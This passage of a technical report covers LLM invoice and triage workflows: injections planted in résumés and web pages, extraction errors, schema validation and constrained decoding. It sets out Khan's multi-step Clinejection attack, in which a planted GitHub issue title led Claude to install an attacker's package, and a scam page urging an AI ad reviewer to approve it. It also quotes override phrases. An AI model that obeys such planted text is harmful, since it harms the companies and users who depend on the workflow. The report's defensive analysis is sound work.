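Zhang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why applicants prefer hiding skills to hiding instructions. Screening systems usually extract a résumé into fields and then compare those fields with the job's requirements. Extraction may drop an instruction, but a hidden "ten years of Python" can end up in the experience field, where a rule written in code will accept it. An invoice workflow where code chooses the branch has the same weakness. Hidden keywords also work on older software, and the researchers found them in résumés from 2019, before LLM-based screening was common.

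The share of flagged résumés in the longer dataset was 0.6–0.8% through 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they did not test either idea. In hireEZ's candidate-matching product, the estimated number of flagged résumés still grew because total applications increased.

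None of this shows that hidden text got anyone an interview. The data did not include hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test attacks on live screening systems because that could have harmed applicants.

### Web pages aimed at automated reviewers

Injections are much rarer on the web than in résumés. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million addresses. With two other sources, they collected about 15,400 injections. Many of these seem to be defensive, with about 4,000 meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and about 3,000 meant to identify bots. Roughly 1,500 were attempts to manipulate someone's reputation.

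Khodayari and colleagues then tested injections on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Across 5,200 trials, compliance peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When models received the page with its structure intact, the rate was 0.2–1.1%. These rates are far below those for injections that researchers wrote themselves. One likely reason is that nearly all the injections on the web were crude overrides, and the most common template was a request for random numbers.

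But the search method contributed to that pattern. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which are common in overrides but absent from falsifications, so a product page with a false safety certificate would not have matched. Google also began with typical phrases when it searched a collection of crawled web pages for injections. The collection covers 2–3 billion pages per month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google describes its findings as attempts.

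The clearest attempt to change an automated routing decision was on a scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the page in December 2025. The scammer had hidden 24 injection attempts in it, using techniques such as zero-size type, invisible characters and encoded text. In some of them, the scammer claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and urged an AI reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 also found a personal website with hidden instructions for AI systems to rate its owner as extremely qualified.

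The scam page is good evidence that someone wanted to get past an automated reviewer, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker. The résumé study and the web searches also don't confirm that planted text sent a real application or payment down the wrong branch. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen. A label changed by an attack looks like any other, so the company may never notice, and a company that does notice has little reason to publish it.

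### Hijacked triage

Software teams use models to triage incoming reports, which means sorting them and deciding what to do next. These reports often contain text from strangers. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) showed that such text can reach a model indirectly. In the demonstration, a customer's note became part of an error message from Cypress, an automated tool for testing web applications, and that message became part of a triage agent's prompt. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (95%). The restrictions around the agent held, so the hijack did no damage.

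Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding assistant, was less fortunate. It develops the assistant on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue". In December 2025 it added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. As Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains, any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine that ran it.

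The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw and described a possible attack in *Clinejection* (2026):

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title contains planted text, and the workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the text and installs a software package that the attacker controls.
3. Code in the package fills a shared store of temporary files with junk, which forces out the legitimate files, and puts altered ones in their place.
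4. A second workflow, which publishes a new version of Cline every night, loads the altered files. They copy the credentials that allow someone to publish software under Cline's name.

In the title for his test, Khan described a tool error, told Claude that it first needed to install a helper package, and asked it to continue the triage afterwards. Claude installed the package in every attempt. Khan ran these tests on a copy of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. He reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, but Cline did not act until he published his findings on February 9. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong credential and left an exposed one active.

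On February 17, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. This version also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. It was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw is legitimate software, that the attacker accessed no user data and that the impact on users was low. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute malware.

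LWN's source states as fact that the attacker obtained the credential through an issue title. The evidence for that is strong but circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a timeline based partly on public GitHub records, lists an account named "glthub-actions" that had opened and closed several test issues by January 31. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between January 31 and February 3, consistent with altered temporary files. He calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it.

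If the attacker got in that way, this is a documented case of a hijacked triage step contributing to real harm. The harm came from Claude's ability to run commands and from the files its workflow shared with the release workflow. If the model could only have returned a label such as "bug" or "question", the same title could at worst have put an issue in the wrong queue. Cline has removed its AI triage workflows and says any future automation will have read-only access and no ability to run commands.

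## How do extraction errors misroute work when nobody is attacking?

A workflow can send a legitimate invoice down the wrong branch because the model misread it. Errors that stop the program are usually easier to notice than those that reach the next step as ordinary values. In most of the examples below, code chooses the route.

### Six kinds of failure

The table shows what the next step can receive when extraction goes wrong on Noordvliet's invoice for 18,400 euros.

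| Failure | What the next step receives | Where the invoice goes |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | Text that is not a complete JSON object | Nowhere, until a fallback picks a branch |
| Missing field | No amount | Review, or pay if the rule treats a missing amount as a small one |
| Invented value | An order number that is not on the invoice | Past any check for missing order numbers |
| Real value from the wrong place | 4,840, the deposit | Pay |
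| Unit, date or decimal error | 18.4 | Pay |
| Contradictory fields | A total of 18,400, a net amount of 4,000 and tax of 840 | Depends on which field the rule reads |

Unparseable output is the easiest error to detect, because the program can't read it. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) described the required format to nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in the prompt, without using any feature that enforces it. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation. In 681 of these, the model had put the JSON object inside a code fence, the backticks that mark code in Markdown. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 640 of the fenced answers, so the overall failure rate is a poor guide to other models.

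Extraction systems sometimes return nothing. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned no result for 43 of them, mostly because the document or the schema exceeded the model's limits.

A missing field can misroute an invoice unless the code sends it for review. Suppose the payment rule is "if the amount is at least 5,000, ask the manager; otherwise, pay". JavaScript treats null as zero in this comparison, so an invoice with a null amount goes to "pay". Reversing the rule to "if the amount is below 5,000, pay; otherwise, ask the manager" gives the same result. The code has to test for a missing amount separately.

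Models sometimes invent a value when the document has none, especially if the schema doesn't let them leave the field empty. *PhantomFill* (2026) isolates this effect by giving models the same input and question in three formats: free text, a JSON form whose fields all accept an answer such as "insufficient evidence", and a JSON form that requires real values. Some inputs contain no evidence for an answer, so any concrete value given for them is made up. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "When the Form Demands an Answer, Language Models Invent One".

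In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Mistral-small filled in fields that were absent from the invoice more often than the larger model did. If the company reviews invoices that lack an order number, and Noordvliet forgets to include one, the invoice skips that review when the model invents "PO-7731".

In a unit, date or decimal error, the model finds the right value on the page but misinterprets it, for example by reading 18.400,00 as 18.4. An invoice for 4,900 British pounds is worth more than 5,000 euros, but the workflow treats it as smaller if the schema has no currency field. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in the Netherlands and March 4 in the United States, so misreading it can send an invoice down the wrong branch if the workflow handles overdue invoices faster. In *Invoice Information Extraction*, a test on 102 invoices,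 unusual date and currency formats were among the main sources of error for the LLM-based extractor.

Code can detect an extraction error that makes fields contradict each other. If the schema asks for the net amount, the tax and the total, code can add the first two and compare the sum with the total. The LLM-based extractor passed 93% of such consistency checks in the same study. The four-field schema in the invoice example has no overlapping amounts to compare. Even when a schema has them, a failed check doesn't show which field is wrong, and a rule that reads only the total won't detect the contradiction.

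### The deposit in place of the total

Suppose Noordvliet's invoice also lists a deposit of 4,840 euros, printed above the total of 18,400. The model returns this:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Noordvliet Pumps BV",
  "amount": 4840,
  "order_number": "PO-7731",
  "route": "pay"
}
```

The code finds Noordvliet in the supplier file, compares 4,840 with 5,000 and chooses "pay", so the manager never hears about a purchase of 18,400 euros. If the program pays the amount it extracted, Noordvliet receives 4,840 euros and later asks for the remaining 13,560. If the company had already paid the deposit, it has now paid it twice.

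The object satisfies the schema, so constrained decoding, which blocks output that would break the schema, would have allowed it. Searching the invoice for the amount would also succeed, because 4,840 is printed there. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a check that also tests whether a value is near the expected label, such as "Total:", because a wrong value can still appear in the document. Checking that the fields add up may also miss the error. The deposit is 4,000 euros plus 21% tax, so if the invoice itemises it, the model could take the net amount, tax and total from the deposit, and the three would agree.

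Dense documents repeat dates, identifiers and amounts in the same format, so a plausible value can end up in the wrong field, as Zhang and colleagues explain in *ExtractBench*. The schema may also contribute, since a field called "amount" leaves open which amount the company wants. While building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reviewed fields on which extraction systems disagreed. If more than one reading was defensible, they rewrote the field's description, for instance by adding what not to confuse it with. Someone building an invoice workflow could similarly ask for "the total including tax, not a deposit or instalment".

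Better-worded prompts don't always prevent extraction errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested models on 750 synthetic bank checks. The commercial models often returned every string on the check that looked like a date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 686 wrong dates and 304 correct ones, all in JSON that a program could read. Five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions and settings, including examples and an explicit date format, raised its date accuracy only from about 79% to 81%.

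### How repairs hide failures

Builders don't want a workflow to stop whenever a model formats an answer badly, so they add code that repairs the answer, asks the model again or substitutes a default. Each of these can turn a visible failure into a plausible wrong value.

Suppose the model copies the amount from the invoice as the text "18.400". A strict validator would reject this because the schema requires a number. But Pydantic, a Python validation library, converts text to numbers by default, and Verma used it with this setting. It would turn "18.400" into 18.4, and the invoice would go to "pay".

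Lenient parsing carries a similar risk. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026), a study of agreement among models, the parser for scores from 1 to 100 accepted the first whole number in that range, even if the reply contained other text. That is reasonable for a score, but a payment program that took the first number from "The deposit is 4840 euros and the total is 18400 euros" would get the deposit instead of the total.

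Removing a code fence is safer because it leaves the values unchanged, but when Verma removed the fences, only 48% of the fenced answers passed validation. The others broke another rule, usually a limit on length, so a program has to validate the answer again after repairing it.

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first answers failed validation, but retries eventually produced a valid answer in 451 of these cases after the program returned the error message to the model. Verma did not test whether the valid answers were correct. If a smudge hides the total and the program returns an error because "amount" must be a number, the model can pass validation by guessing. *LLMStructBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from emails, similarly reports that different prompting strategies shift errors between invalid structure and wrong values.

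Defaults are the most direct way to create a wrong value. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models turn images into structured data, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model can't extract. If such a field has a list of permitted values and no default, the model should use the first value. The first permitted route in the invoice schema is "pay", so under this rule the company would automatically pay any invoice that the model couldn't classify. Putting "review" first would make the rule much safer.

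Code can supply the default too. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), the program tries up to ten times to get a readable answer and can then fall back on "GREEN", one of the valid choices. It records the error in a separate text field, so a later step that reads only the choice would miss it. The main model never triggered this fallback. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* describes a program that reuses the previous estimate after repeated failures. These fallbacks were rare on average but reached a rate of 37.87% in one trial.

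These examples show how easily a fallback can look like a real answer, but they come from research code, where a wrong default costs nobody money, so they are not evidence of how often businesses do the same. Tang and colleagues found that public business workflows on n8n are often set to continue after an error. The next step may then receive an empty item, an error message or older data. A rule that ends in "otherwise, pay" sends an item without an amount to payment.

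The systems that monitor a workflow can also hide failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a production system, describes an audit that counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the audit left them out and reported that every rule held. In another case, 67 checks ran no code for months and passed every time. *FailureAtlas* (2026) notes that standard web monitoring similarly records a success when a well-formed response arrives, even if its content is wrong.

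### Current accuracy

Benchmarks usually report an F1 score, which penalises both missing and surplus values. If C is the number of correct values, M the number the system returned and G the number it should have returned, then:

```
F1 = 2C / (M + G)
```

A high F1 score doesn't mean that most documents are free of errors. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both F1 and the share of error-free documents on 100 synthetic documents with difficult features such as diagrams and unusual definitions. The table compares its results with those of the two other 2026 benchmarks.

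| Benchmark | Documents | System | F1 | Documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ExtractBench*, invoices, receipts and purchase orders | 17 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 99.2% | Not reported |
| *ExtractBench*, all documents | 370 | LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6% | Not reported |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, bank checks | 750 | GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 45.4% |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, bank checks | 750 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on similar checks | 98.5% | 88.9% |
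| *ExtractBench Pro* | 100 | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 59% |
| *ExtractBench Pro* | 100 | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 61% |

The first row is closest to the invoice example. Several other systems scored 97–98% on the same 17 documents, which are too few to rank the leaders. LlamaIndex, which made both versions of *ExtractBench*, also sells LlamaExtract, which had the best overall score in the earlier version.

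The last two rows would be misleading as estimates for ordinary invoices, because the researchers made documents harder when test systems handled them too easily and aimed for extraction tasks that few or no systems could complete perfectly. The rows are more useful as evidence that even the strongest models still make mistakes when a document defines its own terms or spreads a calculation over several pages.

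The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In the study of electricity invoices, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78.39% without examples and 97.61% when the prompt included three sample invoices with correct answers. The second test used only some of the invoice layouts, so the comparison isn't exact, and the model is old. But a company that uses a leading model with a hastily written prompt may not get the accuracy reported in a benchmark.

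### From field errors to wrong branches

An accuracy of 98% per field is realistic for invoices, but the errors add up. Suppose the route depends on five fields, each correct on 98% of invoices, and an error in one field makes an error in another no more or less likely. The share of invoices with all five fields correct is:

```
0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904
```

So 90.4% of invoices are entirely correct, and about 961 of every 10,000 contain at least one error.

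This is close to the worst case. The 10,000 invoices have 50,000 fields, of which 1,000 are wrong. Those errors would affect 1,000 invoices if each fell on a different invoice, but only 200 if they always occurred five to an invoice.

Real errors tend to cluster, because one misunderstanding can cause errors in several fields. *ExtractBench Pro* includes a financial report with later amendments, one of which replaces the earlier tables in full. A system that misses the replacement can get 308 of 3,986 fields wrong from that mistake alone. The overall results also suggest clustering. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. If its errors were independent, it would perfectly extract only about 15% of documents with 50 values, and almost none with several hundred. It actually extracted 59% of the benchmark's documents perfectly.

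Error rates also vary by layout. When Gemini extracted data from electricity invoices without examples in the prompt, 86.91% of the values it returned were correct for the easiest layout and 77.67% for the hardest. The hardest layout had several columns, which the software scrambled when it converted the PDF to text. In an extreme case, Patel and colleagues trained a small model on checks that were all dated 2024. When they gave it 400 checks of a different design, it returned the date 06/05/2024 for every one.

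Clustered errors affect fewer invoices but are systematic. If the model extracts Noordvliet's deposit as the total once, it will probably do so on every invoice with the same layout. Random checks can easily miss this. If Noordvliet sends one in 200 invoices, a random sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them. Testing a few invoices from each supplier would be more reliable.

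Many errors don't change the route. An invoice for 18,400 that is misread as 18,600 still goes to the manager. A misspelled supplier name matches nothing in the company's file, so the invoice goes to review, which takes a clerk's time but releases no money. Errors are expensive when they lead to payment, such as when an amount is misread as less than 5,000.

Suppose one invoice in five exceeds the limit of 5,000 and the model gets 2% of amounts wrong. Of 10,000 invoices, about 40 have both a total above the limit and a wrong amount, and only those with an extracted amount below 5,000 skip the manager. An F1 score counts all these errors equally. *Invoice Information Extraction* recommends also tracking the false auto-approval rate, which directly measures the errors that let invoices skip review, but it does not report that rate for its own systems.

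### The same content in another file format

A workflow can make different decisions about the same content depending on the file format. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial document workflows identical information as plain text, Markdown, JSON and comma-separated values (CSV). In 41.33% of cases, the decision differed between at least two formats. On a task based on health records, OpenAI's workflow was correct in 69.93% of cases with CSV and 98.67% with Markdown.

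The likely cause is the software that opens a file and prepares its content for the model, because this software can change what the model pays attention to. In one example, a model had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. With a plain text file, it considered a leg fracture and correctly gave both patients equal priority. With a CSV file, it relied on the patients' jobs and put one patient first.

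CSV also made decisions less stable. The researchers ran each case three times with the models' randomness setting at zero. On the health records, OpenAI's workflow gave the same decision all three times in 14% of cases with CSV and in over 95% with each of the other formats. Taking the majority decision of the three runs did little to make decisions agree across formats, because all three runs used the same badly prepared input.

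Converting every file to the format that had worked best was more effective, and raised OpenAI's workflow from 69.93% to 98.67%. Zhang and colleagues also report that conversion greatly reduced disagreement between formats, but this result is less informative because little disagreement is possible once every file is in the same format.

None of the tasks involved invoices, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old by late 2026 standards. The size of the effect may be quite different in a current invoice workflow. But any company that measured its workflow's accuracy on PDFs should test again if a supplier starts sending CSV files or an update changes how the software converts PDFs.

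### Failures that a sender provokes

The sender controls a document's length, layout, file type and scan quality, so they can make extraction fail on purpose. Length alone may be enough. In *ExtractBench*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those with more than 50, largely because it left out records. Several other systems timed out on some documents. A dishonest supplier could attach hundreds of pages of product specifications to an invoice and call them supporting documents.

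A failed extraction can help the sender if it leads to a lenient branch, but not if the workflow stops or asks a person for help. Suppose extraction times out, the workflow continues without an amount, and the rule ends in "otherwise, pay". An invoice of any size then skips the manager's review, though a later step must still get the amount from somewhere else, such as a payment file attached to the same email. If the model chooses the route and the program reuses the model's last valid answer after a failure, the sender could submit a small, clear invoice and then a large, unreadable one, which would also be routed to "pay".

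An attacker can also use planted text to make the model break the required format. A validator should stop the schema-breaking attacks that Watson and colleagues tested, but that protects the company only if the program handles the rejection safely. If the program retries three times and then chooses "pay", the attacker only has to make the model break the format on every attempt, which may be easier than making it answer "pay".

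These attacks are inferred from how lenient fallbacks work, and the tests and incidents described so far do not include a confirmed example. They would be hard to recognise because a long attachment or a poor scan contains no planted instruction for a filter to find, and honest suppliers send such documents too. If every failed extraction goes to "review", the workflow doesn't need to distinguish attacks from honest failures, because either one only puts the document in the clerk's queue.

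## What does schema validation check, and what does it let through?

A workflow can send a failed extraction to "review" only if it detects the failure. In step 4 of the invoice example, code checks the form of the model's answer to detect such failures. This check usually has several layers, and builders can also enforce the schema while the model is still writing its answer.

### From parsing to cross-field rules

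The program first tries to parse the model's text as JSON. Parsing fails if a brace is missing or if the model has written "The amount is 18,400 euros" instead of an object. Any well-formed JSON passes this step, even `{"colour": "blue"}`.

The program then checks types and required fields. With the invoice schema, a strict validator rejects an object that lacks a route, has an extra field called "approved_by", or gives the amount as text.

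The schema also limits the route to one of four words, so "approve" fails. It could set a minimum or maximum for a number, or a pattern for text. But a pattern tests only a value's format, so one that requires dates to look like 2026-04-03 may also accept 2026-99-99.

Cross-field rules compare values within the same object. The invoice schema has none, which is why it accepts "pay" together with 18,400. A builder could add this one:

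```json
"if":   { "properties": { "route":  { "const": "pay" } } },
"then": { "properties": { "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMaximum": 5000 } } }
```

An object can now have the route "pay" only if its amount is a number below 5,000. JSON Schema can't add numbers, so ordinary code has to check that the net amount and the tax add up to the total.

### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model writes its answer. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A separate program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid object, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. This is called masking. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give a formula that amounts to this:

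```
q(token) = p(token) / Z    if the schema allows the token
q(token) = 0               if it does not

Z = the sum of p over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose planted text in an invoice has made "pay" the most likely route. The model gives "pay" a probability of 0.55, "manager" 0.25 and "review" 0.10, with practically nothing for "reject". The remaining 0.10 is on tokens that the schema forbids. If each route is a single token, Z is 0.90, and masking has this effect:

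```
pay:      0.55 / 0.90 ≈ 0.61
manager:  0.25 / 0.90 ≈ 0.28
review:   0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11
```

The hijacked route is still the most likely, at 2.2 times the probability of "manager", because the program divides all the allowed probabilities by the same number. Within a single step, masking can remove forbidden tokens but can't change how the allowed ones rank.

Over many tokens, masking can change which answer the model gives. Suppose the model has written "18" in the amount field. It gives a probability of 0.4 to "400", which would complete 18400, and 0.6 to a comma, because it tends to write the amount as 18,400. JSON allows both, since a comma marks the end of a field. After the comma, the model gives 0.95 to "400", which JSON forbids there, and 0.05 to starting the next field.

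Without masking, the model would most likely write "18,400". The parser would reject this, and the workflow could send the invoice to review. With masking, the model can write the comma but not the "400" after it, so it has to go on to the order number, and the result is a valid object with an amount of 18.

| Amount in a valid object | Probability without masking | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|
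| 18400 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 18 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

Without masking, 93% of the valid objects would have the right amount (0.4 out of 0.43). With masking, only 40% would. The probabilities are invented, and a model that has seen a lot of JSON should rarely put a comma inside a number. But Reddy and colleagues show that the effect is general:

```
masked probability of an answer = original probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ)
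```

Each Z is the share of probability on allowed tokens at one step. Masking therefore favours answers that pass through steps where the model gave most of its probability to forbidden tokens.

In one example, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. With constrained decoding, it returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14. It answered correctly when it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the object with the draft in its input. Across six models and four sets of reasoning problems, drafting raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%. Drafting probably wouldn't do much against planted text, because the model would read the same invoice before writing the draft.

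### Why a valid object can be wrong

Call the model's output y, the input x, and the relevant circumstances c, such as whether the pumps arrived. S is the set of all objects that the schema allows. Validity and correctness are then different kinds of property:

```
valid:    y is in S
correct:  y is right for x and c
```

A validator receives only the model's output y, not the invoice. If the model returns the same object for two different invoices, the validator has to accept both or reject both, even if the object is right for only one of them. For example, an object with Noordvliet as the supplier, an amount of 4,840 and the route "pay" is correct for a bill of 4,840 euros but wrong for the bill of 18,400 euros that also lists a deposit of 4,840.

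A hijacked route also passes validation. Each of the four routes is on the list because it is right for some invoices, so the object is valid whichever one an attacker gets the model to choose. Yao and colleagues tested an especially strict version of this check by calling gpt-6-luna through an OpenAI interface that returns one probability for each permitted label, so no answer could fall outside the list. The note that claimed certainty still changed the label of nearly every eligible article. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) similarly found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that limiting a model to a few fixed labels did not stop text planted in security logs from getting attacks labelled as harmless.

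This argument applies to any check that uses only the model's output, including cross-field rules, but not to code that also reads the invoice or the company's own records.

### What validation does stop

An output outside S is never usable, so rejecting it does no harm as long as the program handles the rejection safely. Validation stops malformed objects, free text in place of an object, extra fields and unknown routes. If planted text makes the model reply with its own instructions, add a field that claims the finance director's approval, or answer "pay_immediately", validation rejects the output. Planted text can still pass through any field that accepts free text. The supplier field in the example accepts any string, including an instruction to a model that reads the record later.

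Constrained decoding makes most of these failures impossible. When OpenAI launched its version in 2024, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new GPT-4o model followed complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. Part of the improvement came from training the new model to understand schemas better. According to OpenAI's documentation, developers no longer need to worry about missing required fields or invalid choices from a list. But the documentation also notes that the model may refuse a request for safety reasons or reach its length limit and leave the object incomplete, so a workflow still needs its own check.

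Forcing a model's output to fit a schema can also correct its content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Four of them sometimes produced invalid output without constrained decoding, which raised all five to 100% validity. On one task, two models had returned receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98". When the schema forced them to write numbers, all the values were correct.

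Another task required the models to call one function to search the web and another to send an email. The smallest model called only the search function, with or without constrained decoding. The schema required at least one call, so this incomplete answer was valid. A schema that required two calls would have rejected it, but the model might have produced an empty answer instead. Under constrained decoding, a different model made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

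### How often valid outputs are wrong

*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark especially close to the invoice workflow. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini on five business tasks, including extraction from synthetic invoices and complaints, connecting the model to the tasks in six ways and running each case three times. They then validated every output again with their own code, because a software framework may report success when it has only completed a call to the model.

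Of 1,194 extraction outputs that passed the schema, 642 (54%) scored below the benchmark's quality threshold of 0.99. In a task where the model had to classify support requests, choose a tool and decide whether a person should review the case, the figure was 175 of 551 (32%). An automated check flagged these outputs, and nobody has yet reviewed them to confirm that they are errors.

The 54% also sounds worse than it is. The extraction score is the average share of fields that match, so a single wrong field puts an object below 0.99. In the two setups where every output was valid, the average extraction score was about 0.92, so most fields were right. The 1,194 outputs come from only 100 documents, and GPT-4o mini is an old, small model.

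Shapiro and colleagues also compare the six ways of connecting the model, but that comparison is hard to trust. A plain connection without a framework produced valid output in only 33.3% of extraction runs, but in 100% of runs in a smaller follow-up test. Since the first test had three repetitions, a rate of exactly one third may mean that a technical fault affected two of them.

Newer and larger models show the same gap. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete objects matched the reference answers.

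These figures probably overstate the errors, because the benchmark requires exact matches. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference answer is "American", and one example schema has a free-text field for reasoning, where two correct answers would rarely have the same wording. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. They work for JigsawStack, and the comparison includes the company's own model.

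Li (2026) ran a clearer test of routing in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, giving four open models 300 synthetic restaurant orders and a small menu. The models had to turn each order into a JSON object and mark it as accepted, in need of clarification, or rejected for safety. With the schema enforced, all four produced valid objects every time, but the strongest, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders completely right, and the weakest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0%.

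GPT-OSS 120B did much better on the status, which works like a routing decision. It chose the right status for 98.7% of orders and never accepted an order it should have stopped. Gemma-2-2B accepted such orders in 41.7% of all cases, for example satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. A model with a perfect validity rate can therefore route almost every order correctly or be dangerous to use.

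### When the schema itself causes errors

Enforcing a schema can also make a model's answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 200 requests to schedule a meeting. In one version, the prompt described the JSON object to return. In the other, constrained decoding enforced the same structure. All outputs were valid in both versions, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with constrained decoding.

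In 102 of the 104 failures under constrained decoding, the only mistake was the meeting length. In one case, the model changed a 30-minute meeting to 180 minutes. The schema required a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed, and a calendar program would have booked the longer meeting.

Ray calls this loss of accuracy the "constraint tax" and does not claim that it changes predictably as models grow. The table compares the results with those of Li and Chavan. The tests measure accuracy differently, so only the two figures within each row can be compared.

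| Test | Model | Accuracy without constrained decoding | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, meetings | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 91.5% | 48.0% |
| Ray, short puzzles | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0% | 23.7% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks | Llama-3.2-1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Chavan, 14 tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 99.1% |
| Li, restaurant orders | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Li, restaurant orders | GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% |

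Constrained decoding can help or hurt small models a lot. One likely reason for the difference is how often a model gets the format wrong without it. Chavan's two Llama models produced invalid output on about a fifth of the tasks, so constrained decoding had errors to fix. In Ray's meeting test, there were no format errors to fix, so constrained decoding only did harm. Ray also found that one small model that was bad at writing JSON became more accurate under constrained decoding.

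The best evidence for large models is Li's result for GPT-OSS 120B. The drop of 1.7 percentage points could be due to chance, because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.7. A collapse like the one in the meeting test is therefore very unlikely for that model on that task. The constraint tax is probably small for a company that uses a large model with the four-field invoice schema, and the company can easily check by running the same invoices with and without the constraint.

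Models often fail to produce valid output for large schemas. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) tested this with a separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, that has long documents and deeply nested schemas. The share of valid outputs was 51% when the prompt described the schema and 37% with the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No model produced a valid object for a schema with 369 fields in either mode. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that providers designed the structured output modes for simpler schemas. A program can detect this kind of failure, unlike a meeting of the wrong length.

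Field names can also affect the answers. A model writes a field's name before its value, so the name becomes part of the text that influences the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, tested this on school-level maths problems by changing only the name of the field for the working, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. Accuracy rose from 81.27% to 89.08% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.50% to 48.45% for Llama-3.2-3B.

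Le tested only open models, seven of them, with up to 14 billion parameters. Many of the effects on a harder set of maths problems were too small to be conclusive, and the size of the effect on invoice fields is unknown. Still, a builder who renames "amount" to "total_including_tax" has changed the model's instructions as well as the format, and should test the workflow again.

### Would a stricter schema be enough?

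A stricter schema could encode the company's business rules, some of which are very useful. The table shows what happens to five possible objects for Noordvliet's 18,400-euro invoice when the company adds the rule that "pay" requires an amount below 5,000.

| Amount and route in the object | Original schema | With the rule for "pay" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,400, manager | Accepted | Accepted | Yes |
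| 18,400, pay | Accepted | Rejected | No |
| 18.4, pay | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 4,840, pay | Accepted | Accepted | No |
| 18,400, reject | Accepted | Accepted | No |

The rule stops the simplest hijack, in which planted text changes only the route. An attacker now has to falsify the amount as well, so a workflow where the model picks the route gains some of the protection of one where code picks it. The rule doesn't catch a misread total or protect an honest supplier whose invoice the model wrongly rejects.

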